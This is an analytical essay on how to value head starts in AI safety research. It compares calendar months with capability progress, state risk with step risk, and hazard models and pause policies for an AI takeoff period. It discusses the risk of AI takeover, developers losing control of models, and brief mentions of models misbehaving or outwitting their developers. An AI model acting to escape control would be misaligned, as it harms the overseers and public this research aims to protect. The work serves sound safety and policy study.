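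Gan's figures of six and twelve months come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that the United States is 4 to 8 months ahead of China in raw capability and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan calculates how much of the follower's progress must come from copying for both estimates to hold. In the full model, the share is about 81% at the start. In the simplified version, it is 94% if the lead is 4 months and 58% if it is 8. Nobody has measured the share directly.

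The catch-up time also depends on compute. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. The leader made the same progress with the smaller stock of chips it had six months earlier, so a follower with today's chips can go faster even without copying.

When both countries pause, the measures move in different directions. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months while capability stands still, and asks how quickly the follower could catch up if it secretly restarted.

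| Time since the pause began | Capability gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0.058 on the capability index | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | Unchanged | 18 months | 8.6 months |
| 24 months | Unchanged | 30 months | 5.7 months |

Two years after the pause begins, the follower is both two and a half years behind the leader and less than six months from catching up. The first figure is the calendar lag under Gan's definition, since the leader reached the follower's level six months before the pause.

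*Some thoughts on automating alignment research* defines the cautious coalition's lead as the number of months its rivals need to reach its current capability level. The coalition keeps that lead only if it advances from that level as fast as its rivals later will. Suppose the coalition takes six months to gain its next 0.6 OOM. Rivals who reach the same starting point six months later, with better AI tools, might need only three months for the same gain. The coalition's lead would then shrink from six months to three, even though it never slowed down.

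The same distinction between calendar lag and calendar lead applies to safety projects. Suppose a second lab publishes its own deception test six months after the first. Those six months are a calendar lag, not necessarily the first lab's calendar lead. If the second lab borrowed ideas from the first lab's papers, it might have needed a year without them. If it relaxed once a working test existed, it might otherwise have finished in three months. We can't tell which happened from the publication dates alone.

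### When the multipliers change partway

The formula v × w × c ÷ s treats both multipliers as constant, but they could change while the second lab is working. The lab then finishes when the work it has done, month by month, adds up to w:

∫ s(t) dt = w, from the actual date to the counterfactual date

AI capability rises by v × c ÷ s during each unit of that work, with c and s at their values at the time. The capability lead is therefore v × w times the average of c ÷ s, with every unit of work weighted equally. If c and s are always equal, the lead stays at v × w no matter how suddenly they rise.

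Small differences in timing can matter a lot, though. Suppose capability and safety research both become ten times as fast at the end of March. By then the second lab has done three of its six months of work, and it does the rest in nine days. The project's lead is 3.3 months, or 0.5 OOM. Now suppose the safety team gets the new tools a month after the capability team does. The second lab works at its old speed through April while AI advances ten times as fast, then finishes the last two months of work in six days. The lead is 4.2 months, or 1.25 OOMs, so the one-month delay more than doubles the capability lead.

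Counting accumulated work instead of months also helps when compute changes the pace of research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) calls this measure a "research clock". In the paper's scenario, capability research takes half of a company's compute, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. The model assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so halving the compute for capability research cuts its speed to about 71%. If the company's total compute stayed the same, the takeoff period would last 7.5 months longer. But compute doubles every six months, so the slowed company does its later research with more chips and finishes only 4.1 months late. A forecast based on the initial slowdown would therefore predict nearly twice the actual delay.

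A one-month lead covers the most capability at the end of the takeoff period. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, research at full speed is 28 times as fast then as at the start, so a month covers about a quarter of the capability index, compared with about 1% at the start.

Uncertainty about the counterfactual date adds another error. Suppose AI progresses at 1 OOM a year for six months and then at ten times that pace, and an institution is equally likely to act in three months or in nine. The average date is six months away, which gives a capability lead of 0.5 OOM. But a three-month lead covers 0.25 OOM and a nine-month lead covers 3 OOMs, so the average capability lead is about 1.6 OOMs. When progress is accelerating, converting only the best guess of the date will usually underestimate the capability lead. Converting each plausible date and then taking the average avoids this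 error.

### Partial rediscovery

Other researchers rarely produce exactly the same result. The second lab might publish a weaker deception test on 1 April and a complete one on 1 July. If the weaker test provides 60% of the benefit, the project has brought 60% of the benefit forward by three months and the other 40% by six. The average head start is then 4.2 months, or 3.5 OOMs at a steady tenfold pace, compared with 5 OOMs if the second lab had published nothing until July.

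This works only if the benefit can be gained in parts. A test that misses a particular kind of lie might be worthless for that purpose, or harmful if people trust it too much. In that case, the weaker test shouldn't reduce the project's lead at all.

The value of s should be the speed-up for the work that others would have to redo, which could be very different from the average for safety research. If AI can't speed up a third of the second lab's six months of work but makes the rest ten times as fast, s is 2.5. If AI progress is also ten times as fast, the capability lead is 2 OOMs, four times what it would be if all the work went ten times as fast.

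It is harder to estimate whether anyone would have rediscovered the result at all. Ogburn and Thomas published a list of nearly 150 independent discoveries in 1922, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray famously submitted patent applications for the telephone at nearly the same time. But Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, argues that such lists show only that independent discovery is possible. They leave out discoveries that nobody else was close to making, so a funder can't use them to estimate how long a typical result would have taken to reappear.

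Better evidence comes from knowledge that people lost and later found again. *Which scientific discovery was most ahead of its time?* gives the example of al-Kindi's frequency analysis, which breaks codes by counting how often each letter appears. When a later scholar works out the same method without knowing about the earlier work, the time between the two discoveries shows roughly how long the world would have waited without the first. Similarly, if a company keeps an interpretability result private and an outside team finds it nine months later, nine months is a direct estimate of the lead that publication would have given. The estimate is good only if nothing leaked, for example through staff who moved between companies.

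### Results that need other results

A deception test that reads a model's internal computations may be useless until outside auditors have secure access to those computations. Suppose a project delivers the test on 1 January instead of 1 July, but another team won't finish the access system until 1 May. Auditors can then start testing on 1 May instead of 1 July, so the six-month head start gives a useful lead of two months. If the access system isn't ready until September, the useful lead is zero.

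The capability lead should cover the same shorter period. At ten times the baseline pace, the test arrives 5 OOMs early, but auditing starts only 1.67 OOMs early. Counting all 5 OOMs would credit the project with progress made before its test was in use.

In other cases a lead carries over to later results. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* describes a simple model in which scientists make one important discovery a year and have to make them in sequence. If someone makes the 2025 discovery in 2024, every later discovery also arrives a year sooner.

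That model assumes research keeps a steady pace. If safety research speeds up, the head start is still the same amount of work but fewer months. Suppose a project puts a chain of safety research 12 months of baseline work ahead, and safety research later becomes three times as fast and AI progress ten times as fast. The chain is then four months ahead, or 3.3 OOMs. If safety research had also become ten times as fast, the chain would be 1.2 months ahead, or 1 OOM.

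A wait anywhere in a chain of results can use up the lead. If the third result needs a year-long trial that can't start until a government office opens on a set date, the researchers with the head start will have to wait along with everyone else. The same happens if the next step needs an AI that doesn't exist yet.

A result can also change how fast later work goes. The formula w ÷ s fits the additive model in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, where finished work is simply subtracted from a fixed total. In the multiplicative model, better human understanding lets people get more out of AI researchers, so an early result can raise s itself. If W is the baseline work still to do, raising the safety multiplier from s₁ to s₂ saves:

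W ÷ s₁ − W ÷ s₂ months

Suppose a project's result raises s from 3 to 4. With 60 months of baseline work left, the remaining research takes 15 months instead of 20, so the project saves five months. With 12 months left, it saves one month. Under the additive model, a project that completes six months of baseline work saves two months at s = 3, however much work is left. Results that improve how people direct AI researchers are therefore worth most when a lot of work remains.

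One commenter on that discussion doubts that human skill at directing AI will limit research for long. They expect research to be limited by whether people can safely use the most powerful models at all, which would favour work on methods for supervising AI. In the formula, that work also raises s for every safety project that uses those models.

Another suggestion from the discussion is to work now on problems where AI will struggle to speed up progress, such as conceptual questions and policy. On these problems, s stays close to 1, so six months of work finished today remains nearly six months ahead even after other research accelerates. The discussion also suggests working on problems that a few years of human effort could make easy to hand over to AI, for example by defining them clearly enough for agents to work on. Progress on these might look small at the time, since the results would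 arrive only once AI took over.

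## Which unit tracks the risk of catastrophe

If the ranking of two projects depends on whether speed-up is measured in calendar time or capability progress, a funder needs a reason to prefer one unit. The natural test is which unit tracks the risk of catastrophe, because a head start is worth more when more of that risk falls within it.

### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom separates two kinds of danger. A *state risk* comes from being in a certain situation and grows with the time spent there. The longer a soldier keeps his head above the parapet, the more likely a sniper is to hit him. Asteroids are a state risk for humanity. A *step risk* comes from making a transition, and it doesn't depend in any simple way on how long the transition takes, just as running through a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

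Bostrom then imagines a lever that changes the speed of large-scale developments, such as technology and economic growth, while daily life goes on at its normal speed. Someone who worries only about state risks should push the lever towards "fast", provided humanity has a realistic chance of reaching a safer condition afterwards, because doubling the speed halves the years of exposure along the way. For a step risk, the lever changes when the dangerous step comes but has no direct effect on how dangerous it is, although a slower approach may give people more time to prepare.

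Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI itself. According to *Superintelligence 27*, another guide from the reading group on his book, this is a large part of why he considered fast progress in computer hardware undesirable. The guide includes a counterargument from Kenzi Amodei based on the "Great Filter", the unknown obstacle that would explain why nobody has seen other civilisations in space. If the obstacle lies ahead of us and isn't AI, waiting is more dangerous than Bostrom thought.

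Months suit a state risk and capability suits a step risk. Suppose that without the deception test, companies run a 0.1% risk of disaster for every month they use their models, and a separate 1% risk for every OOM of effective compute they add. The test halves both risks and arrives on 1 January instead of 1 July. (All these numbers are invented.)

| AI progress, January to July | State risk avoided | Step risk avoided |
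|---|---|---|
| Steady, 0.6 OOM | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Ten times as fast, 6 OOMs | 0.3 points | 3 points |
| Fully paused | 0.3 points | 0 |

The state column follows the calendar lead, which is six months in every row. The step column follows the capability lead.

The table unrealistically holds the monthly risk at 0.1% however capable the models become. A month of running a model that can outwit its developers is presumably riskier than a month of running a current one. If the monthly risk rises with capability, the state risk avoided in the tenfold case would exceed 0.3 points, and counting months would no longer measure even the state risk correctly.

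### Does the danger follow the calendar or progress?

A related question in economics is whether bringing all progress forward by a year would be a lasting gain, given that progress has made lives better on average. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that the answer depends on what eventually ends humanity.

Suppose quality of life is 100 this year and rises by 2 a year, and humanity has 50 years left. If a burst of progress moves everything forward by a year, people skip the year at 100. If an asteroid will end humanity on a fixed date, people still get 50 years, and the last is a new year at 200, so the burst adds 100 in total. But if humanity ends because it invents a weapon it can't control, the burst brings that invention forward by a year too, so people lose the year at 100 and get nothing in exchange. Ord compares this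 to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

Ord's examples of endings set by the calendar are the sun burning out, a supervolcano and an asteroid. Endings set by progress include nuclear war and running out of resources too early. He doesn't try to settle which kind is more likely, and he allows for endings that depend partly on each. He criticizes people who study the value of progress for rarely asking this question, but he doesn't argue that progress is bad.

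Ord's burst moves everything forward together. The deception test would arrive a year sooner, but so would the first model dangerous enough to need it. The test would be early by the calendar but no earlier relative to the danger. A safety project tries to move one thing forward relative to the rest, which Ord calls differential progress.

His distinction also applies to the choice of unit, which depends on whether a disaster would strike at a certain date or at a certain level of capability. Suppose a single disaster is coming and the deception test would prevent it. If it is equally likely to strike at any time in the next 60 months, a six-month lead has a 10% chance of covering the moment it strikes, whatever AI developers do. If it will instead strike at an unknown level of capability, equally likely to be anywhere in the next 10 OOMs, the same six-month lead has a 6% chance at the steady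 pace, 60% at ten times that pace and zero during a pause.

### Can faster progress reduce risk?

Economists have tried to add the two kinds of risk together. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that speeding up technology across all sectors tends to lower the chance that a man-made catastrophe ever happens, even if it temporarily raises the danger per year. One reason is that acceleration shortens the time spent at each level of technology, and the other is that richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. Risk may therefore rise and then fall as a society grows, and faster growth makes the decline start sooner.

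The first reason follows from a short calculation. Let v be the pace of progress, in units of capability a month. Gaining an amount ΔF of capability takes ΔF ÷ v months. If state risk adds h a month and step risk adds k for every unit of capability gained, the total over the stretch is approximately:

risk = h × ΔF ÷ v + k × ΔF

Only the state term contains v. Going faster shrinks that term and doesn't change the step term, so in this simple version going faster always reduces the risk.

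Earlier work on the trade-off between growth and safety mostly assumed that standing still carries no risk. In the later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that this assumption fails once any risky technology exists. They find that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) explains that stopping forever can lower step risk, which they call transition risk, because nobody then runs the advanced experiments that cause it. Speeding up leaves step risk unchanged if it only moves the same experiments to an earlier date.

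These results don't transfer neatly to a race between AI companies, because they describe every sector accelerating at once, while the worry about automated AI research is that capabilities will speed up more than safety. A funder also can't rely on society spending more on safety as it gets richer when the whole period of danger might last a year or two. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves make an exception for sufficiently extreme failures of policy. Their argument does show that a longer wait has its own downside, which anyone who measures safety purely by capability would miss.

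### A model with both kinds of risk

Gan puts state risk, step risk and safety research into one model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Capability F, the index that runs from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period, grows at this rate:

rate of F = φ(F) × √(x × K)

K is the company's total compute and x is the share it spends on capability research. φ(F) is how productive research is with help from a model at level F. Gan assumes that φ rises tenfold over the takeoff period. Compute doubles every six months and research speed grows with its square root, so compute alone doubles research speed every twelve months.

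With a constant research share, the equation has an exact solution. Dividing by φ(F) and adding up from the start gives:

1 − 10^(−F) = 0.492 × (2^(t/12) − 1)

so that

F(t) = −log₁₀[1 − 0.492 × (2^(t/12) − 1)]

Here t is the number of months since the Automated Coder, and 0.492 is the value that makes F reach 1 after 18 months.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which Gan measures by the protection it gives. The danger at any moment is:

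monthly hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × rate of F] × e^(−S)

The h(F) term is the state risk of running a model at level F for a month. The k(F) term is the step risk per unit of capability, and multiplying it by the monthly increase in F gives the step risk per month. Knowledge reduces both risks by the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

At the company's usual level of safety effort, S grows by 0.086 a month, and each month's growth cuts all later hazard by about 8.3%. Halving the hazard takes about eight months. By month 18, S has reached 1.55, and the hazard is about a fifth of what it would be with no safety research.

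To get from hazards to a probability, Gan adds up the monthly hazard over the whole period. If the total is H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a total of 1.386 gives 75%. A monthly hazard can be above 1 because it is a rate. For example, a hazard of 1.2 held for a month gives a chance of about 70%.

Almost every number here is an assumption. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan describes them as the project's judgments, used to build a scenario. Gan chose the even split between state and step risk, the tenfold gain in research productivity, and a hazard curve that puts three quarters of the danger in the second half of the index. The paper and its companions are working papers from November 2026. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the simulations, then checked the output.

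The 0.086 has an especially weak basis, because nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Gan derived it from another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that a regime of outside risk assessors would cut the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that regime as equivalent to an extra year of safety research at the start, and solves for the productivity that gives 40%. Using the 0.086 therefore means assuming that one year of research at the usual level removes about 64% of the hazard that follows.

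Other estimates of the overall danger are much lower than the 75%, though they don't cover exactly the same event or period. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10%.

### Where the danger falls

The equations give the following path for a company that develops at full speed.

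| Months since the Automated Coder | Capability index | Share of total hazard already past |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 3% |
| 12 | 0.29 | 11% |
| 15 | 0.49 | 24% |
| 17 | 0.75 | 52% |
| 18 | 1.00 | 100% |

The last month covers 19 times as much of the index as the first. It contains 48% of the hazard, compared with 0.4% in the first month. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the 2.9 months that make up the second half of the index.

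Over the whole period, the hazard per month rises about 255-fold, from 0.0047 to 1.20, because research becomes 28 times as fast and each unit of capability becomes nine times as dangerous. Measuring by capability instead of months removes only the effect of research speed. In this scenario, capability therefore tracks the danger far better than months do, but equal gains in capability still don't carry equal risk.

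This result follows partly from Gan's assumptions. Gan sets the hazard for each unit of capability directly, so capability was bound to look like the better unit. If the model had contained only one constant state risk, each month would have accounted for one eighteenth of the hazard, and months would have tracked the risk exactly.

The steepness also depends on AI making research faster. If φ stayed constant and the takeoff period still lasted 18 months, the second half of the index would take 6.8 months instead of 2.9. Doubling the takeoff period to 36 months, with Gan's other assumptions unchanged, would lengthen the second half only from 2.9 months to about four.

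Gan also assumes that the danger ends at TED-AI, for instance because an AI that capable and still under control could help align its successors. In an alternative version, a quarter of the total hazard comes after TED-AI and fades as safety knowledge grows. The last month of the takeoff period then contains about 36% of the hazard, and the month after it about 2%. The hazard after TED-AI is a state risk because the index has stopped rising, so only the calendar lead would matter for it.

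State and step risk are equal at every point on Gan's full-speed path, so they differ only when the pace changes. Suppose the company took two months instead of one over the last quarter of the index and gained no extra safety knowledge from the added time. At full speed, that quarter carries a hazard of about 0.66, half from each kind of risk. At half speed, the step risk stays at 0.33 while the state risk doubles to 0.66, for a total of 0.99, or about 0.50 per month. A one-month lead would then cover half as much capability as before but three quarters as much hazard. Counting only capability would understate the lead's value, while counting only months would overstate it.

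### What a month's head start is worth

Suppose safety research as a whole enters the takeoff period one month ahead and stays ahead. S is then 0.086 higher at every date, and every hazard is 0.9175 times what it would have been:

1.386 × 0.9175 = 1.272, and 1 − e^(−1.272) = 72.0%

The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 72%, or three percentage points. If the extra month of knowledge helped only in the second half of the index, the calculation would be:

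1.386 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9175) = 1.30, and 1 − e^(−1.30) = 72.8%

About three quarters of the benefit therefore falls in the last three months. If the knowledge helped only in the final month, the chance would still fall to 73.6%, giving nearly half of the full benefit.

When the starting risk is lower, the extra month removes fewer percentage points but the same proportion of the hazard. It would lower a 25% chance at full speed to 23.2%, and a 10% chance to 9.2%.

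The three-point drop is also the effect of a month of *all* the safety research in the model, which is far more than one project does. A project that contributes one hundredth of a month's knowledge would lower the 75% by about 0.03 points.

The benefit lasts to the end only if the rest of the field never catches up. For a result that would have arrived later anyway, the saving is only:

hazard avoided = share of hazard the result removes × hazard between the actual and counterfactual dates

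Suppose the deception test removes 10% of the hazard while people use it, and a project delivers it one month sooner. The value of that month depends heavily on when it falls.

| Month gained | Capability covered | Share of total hazard | Fall in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.013 | 0.4% | 0.01 points |
| 12th | 0.045 | 2.2% | 0.08 points |
| 15th | 0.081 | 6.0% | 0.2 points |
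| 18th | 0.251 | 48% | 1.7 points |

Before rounding, the last month is worth about 140 times as much as the first, but only about seven times as much per unit of capability covered. A funder who measured the four leads only in months would rate them equally, while one who used the capability index would rank them correctly and get much closer to their relative values.

Still, a small error in the forecast could reverse the choice between projects. Two projects might each deliver the test a month sooner, one in month 15 and the other in month 18. The second looks eight times as good. But if the dangerous stage of the takeoff period comes two or three months sooner than forecast, only the first project's test arrives in time for the worst of it. The table doesn't show the advantage of delivering early enough to cover several possible dates.

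### If safety research gets easier or old results stop working

In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research adds the same 0.086 at every stage, and all of it keeps working on later models. Both assumptions are doubtful.

Gan therefore also tries a version in which safety research is three times as productive at TED-AI as at the Automated Coder, and another in which half of all knowledge stops applying during the takeoff. Gan uses these versions to decide when to pause, and they can also show when one extra month of safety research does the most good. In every row of the table below, the rest of the scenario is readjusted to keep the chance at full speed at 75%.

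| Assumption about safety research | Chance of catastrophe if the extra month's work comes at the start | Chance if it comes halfway through the index (month 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant productivity, nothing lost | 72.0% | 72.8% |
| Productivity triples, nothing lost | 72.0% | 71.1% |
| Constant productivity, half lost | 73.1% | 73.2% |
| Productivity triples, half lost | 73.1% | 71.8% |

When nothing changes, early work is better because it protects more of the period. Once productivity triples, a month of work halfway through adds about 0.149 to S instead of 0.086, which more than makes up for missing the first quarter of the hazard. When knowledge goes out of date, early and late work are almost equally good. With both changes, late work is better by 1.3 points.

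The figures are for extra work that does not slow development. A company that paused development to do the work would also spend a month exposed to the risk from its existing model, which makes late work less attractive.

Rising productivity also means that a month's work at the start of the takeoff period would take about ten days by the end. If safety research were always a full calendar month ahead, its extra knowledge would grow to about 0.26 by the end, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to roughly 68%. If a project only finished one month's work early, the chance would fall to 72%. A forecast made three years ago that a project would keep the field "a month ahead" could mean either.

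Gan assumes that results go out of date when the models change, so old knowledge loses value with capability progress rather than with calendar time. Knowledge gained at the Automated Coder loses 29% of its value over the first 15 months, another 29% of what is left over the last three, and nothing during a pause. A deception test that relies on the internal structure of current models might fit this pattern well. One that relies on general facts about how people detect lies might last much longer, and one that fails completely after the first big change in architecture would fit neither of Gan's versions.

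No measurement shows which row is closest to the truth. The study of Anthropic's alignment agents offers a little evidence that results carry over, since the agents' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the takeoff period would involve a far bigger change.

### If the pace itself is dangerous

In Gan's equation, the step risk per month is proportional to the pace. A company that goes twice as fast faces twice the monthly step risk for half as many months, so the total step risk is unchanged. Speed is dangerous in the model only because a faster company reaches each level of capability with fewer months of safety research behind it. If safety research achieved nothing, developing more slowly at a steady research share would increase the danger by adding months of state risk.

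Speed could also be dangerous in itself. A company that trains a new model every week may skip tests or miss the warning signs from one model before it starts on the next. The step risk would then rise more than in proportion to the pace. In the passage that 2PM quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that in this case faster growth adds to the transition risk, so there can be a best speed. That speed stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

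Suppose AI gains one order of magnitude (OOM), the state risk is 0.1% a month, and the step risk is 1% a month when the pace is 0.1 OOM a month. The monthly step risk is proportional to the pace in one version of this example and to the square of the pace in the other.

| Pace (OOMs a month) | Months taken | State risk | Step risk, proportional | Step risk, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
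| 0.1 | 10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If step risk is proportional to the pace, the total risk falls from about 3% at the slowest pace to about 1.1% at the fastest. If step risk is proportional to the square of the pace, the total is lowest, at about 2%, when the pace is 0.1 OOM a month. Halving or doubling that pace raises the total to about 2.5%, and going ten times as fast raises it to about 10%.

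In the squared version, neither unit is enough on its own, because a funder valuing the deception test's six-month lead would need to know both how much capability it covers and how quickly developers get through it. At ten times the pace, the lead covers ten times as many OOMs and each is ten times as dangerous, so it covers about a hundred times as much step risk, as long as the risks are small enough to add together.

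There is little evidence about whether real step risk behaves this way. Gan keeps the proportional version but acknowledges that a steeper one could change the results for companies that catch up quickly after a pause. The two versions would be hard to tell apart in advance. Nobody has yet seen AI capabilities advance at ten times the current pace, and if risk rises more steeply only at the highest speeds, data from slower speeds would fit both versions about equally well.

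## Lead time and pauses: where in AI development the months fall

If a faster pace makes each step of progress more dangerous, governments and companies could lower the risk by slowing down. Most plans for doing so measure the time gained in months, such as a year-long pause or a few months' lead over rivals. But a month with an Automated Coder and a month with AI just short of top-expert-dominating AI can differ greatly in how dangerous they are and how much safety research people get done.

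### What the plans assume

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks five plans by how much political will they need. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation gives the world about ten years, with heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for focused safety work. Under Plan C, the leading AI company spends its own lead of two to nine months on preventing misalignment. Under Plan D, the company does little, but a small team inside it works on the problem with limited compute. Under Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, so the priority is to build political will.

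Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover run from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. They don't isolate the effect of an extra month of lead. Plan A has far more time than Plan C, but it also has cooperating governments and more money for safety, and any of these could account for its lower risk.

The plans also need different AI systems. A slow takeoff lets people work with each generation of models for a long time before the next one arrives. Plan C aims for a quick *handoff*, in which AI systems take over the safety work from people, and Greenblatt warns that this handoff could be "janky". A company can't hand the work over until it has an AI that can do it, so two to nine months of lead would help little with a handoff if the company used them up long before then.

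The more that improved AI speeds up safety research, the more it matters when a company uses its lead. A company with a nine-month lead could use it either at the Automated Coder milestone or three quarters of the way along the capability index in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Under that paper's assumptions, the later model makes capabilities research about 5.6 times as fast as the earlier one does, for the same compute. If safety research sped up as much, nine months at the later point would allow as much work as about 50 months at the earlier one. If the productivity of safety research only tripled over the whole takeoff period, they would allow as much as about 20. If safety research didn't speed up at all, the company would get nine months of work at either point.

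Waiting for better AI is itself dangerous, because the company has to pass through stages where it might lose control of its models. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* considers whether a responsible leader willing to slow down for several months should stop as soon as it might be unable to control smarter models, or continue to a higher target level and stop there. The roadmap favours accepting some risk of losing control in the earlier stages to have more time to make the handoff safe. Another plan calls for more than three years between the first AI systems that people could trust with the work and the point when competition forces anyone to build substantially superhuman ones.

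The AI Futures Project has its own Plan A. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes it as roughly a decade of slower, transparent development instead of a race. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Unlike Greenblatt's figures in months alone, this plan specifies both how long the pause lasts and how capable AI is when it begins.

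### Four ways to slow down

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to slow frontier development.

| Option | Example of the rule | What the rule counts |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies may not improve their strongest models and use all their compute to serve customers | Months |
| Minimum compute shares | At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | Share of compute |
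| Older models for research | AI may help with AI research only if it finished training at least nine months ago | Age of the model |
| Risk threshold | Each company may cause at most a 1% existential risk a month, as judged by outside assessors | Risk per month |

The project would start with the simplest option and move to harder ones, choosing either the compute shares or the nine-month lag. It treats the pause as a stopgap, since companies could still stockpile training data and make their existing models cheaper to run. The shares in the table would leave 5% of compute for capability research. Companies would have to publish their safety research because regulators can't easily tell it apart from capability research. If a company used the safety share to improve its models, its rivals could read the resulting research.

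How much capability the nine-month lag removes depends on when the rule takes effect. Suppose a company on the full-speed path from the last section comes under the rule in month 9 of the takeoff period. It has to go back to the models of month 0, which are 0.18 behind on the capability index, and its research slows to about two thirds of its former speed. If the rule arrives in month 17 instead, the same nine months cover 0.60 of the index, and research slows to a quarter of its former speed. The project sees this as an advantage because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose a rule that would have little effect if progress stayed slow.

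The project thinks the risk threshold would be the best option if a government could run it well. A company could keep advancing while it had strong evidence of safety, but it would have to act if it caught a model misbehaving. But the threshold depends on the assessors' judgment. Companies would press them for low risk estimates, and a hostile government could use the process to punish a company it disliked.

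A monthly limit on the hazard can also allow a high total risk. Gan's scenario caps the combined hazard from all companies at 0.049 a month, and the takeoff period may last up to 30 months. If the hazard stayed at the cap throughout, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly more than the 75% at full speed. The chance is far lower under the policies Gan simulates, because the hazard is well below the cap for most of the period. A budget for the whole takeoff period would limit the total risk directly.

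### Where a constant share puts the extra months

The AI Futures Project objects to fixed compute shares mainly because most of the extra time comes at relatively low levels of capability. It would rather have the time late in the takeoff period, when going too fast is more dangerous and smarter AI could help with alignment and governance.

Gan's equations show how large this effect could be. Suppose a company cuts capability research from 50% of its compute to 7.7%, which stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so at any given date and level of capability the company is about 2.55 times slower. But its total compute keeps doubling every six months, so the delay doesn't grow in proportion:

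2^(slowed month ÷ 12) − 1 = 2.55 × (2^(full-speed month ÷ 12) − 1)

A milestone the company would have reached in month 6 at full speed now arrives around month 12.5, and one it would have reached in month 17 arrives around month 28.7. The table applies the formula to each quarter of the capability index.

| Part of the index | Share of full-speed hazard | Months at full speed | Months at 7.7% | Extra months |
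|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 9% | 11.0 | 20.5 | 9.5 |
| Second quarter | 16% | 4.1 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Third quarter | 27% | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Last quarter | 48% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

About 11 of the 12 extra months fall in the first half of the index, which accounts for a quarter of the danger. The second half takes 3.8 months instead of 2.9. By then, the company's stock of chips has had an extra year to grow, so 7.7% of it provides much more compute than it did at the start.

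This supports the project's description of where the time falls. The early months aren't necessarily wasted, though, because people can use them for research that protects later models.

### Pausing early

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan examines a plan that puts all the extra time at the beginning. For a year after the Automated Coder, the company stops capability research and uses all its compute for safety. Then it resumes development at the pace it would have had without the pause.

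The second stage needs only a small share of the company's compute, because compute keeps growing while the company waits. Compute doubles every six months, so after a year the company has four times as much. At full speed it would have spent half its compute on capability research, and an eighth of the larger stock is the same number of chips. An eighth of its current compute always equals half of what it had a year earlier, so each milestone arrives exactly 12 months late. The other seven eighths can go to safety research or customers.

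If all compute goes to safety research, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario falls from 75% to 2%. Customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Another version pauses for 7.5 months, then gives 21% of compute to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. It leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose about 4% of the value.

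Neither version adds time to the most dangerous stretch, and the company still crosses the second half of the index in 2.9 months. All the protection comes from what the company learned beforehand, so the result depends on early safety research continuing to work on much stronger models. If half of that knowledge stopped applying along the way, the plan could keep the risk below the scenario's cap only if safety research were more productive than Gan mainly assumes.

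The company also has to learn enough in the extra months. To get under the cap, it must cut the final model's hazard by a factor of 57, which takes nearly six halvings. At the productivity Gan assumes, putting all compute on safety halves the hazard about every 2.9 months, so the cuts take at least 17 months. The company has 30, counting the year of delay. If safety research is only slightly more than half as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months isn't enough, however the company arranges them.

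Gan then asks when a 12-month pause does the most good. In this comparison, the company moves its capability compute into safety research during the pause, then returns to its usual safety effort. The table shows how much the pause lowers the 75% chance of catastrophe.

| Productivity of safety research by TED-AI | Knowledge that still works at TED-AI | Best month to start the pause | Fall if the pause starts at once | Fall if it starts in the best month |
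|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Delaying the pause helps noticeably only when better AI makes safety research more productive and early results also go out of date. Even then, the best time to start it is month 9.2, when the company is less than a fifth of the way along the capability index. By the last two or three months, some of the step risk that a pause could have reduced has already passed, and the company has to spend the pause with a model that is already dangerous. In the main scenario, with safety research at its usual level, starting a pause after month 15.9 increases the risk.

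This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's preference for late months, and the disagreement is mainly about how much capable AI helps with safety research. A threefold gain isn't enough to justify waiting until the end, but a much larger one might be, and nobody has measured how large the gain is.

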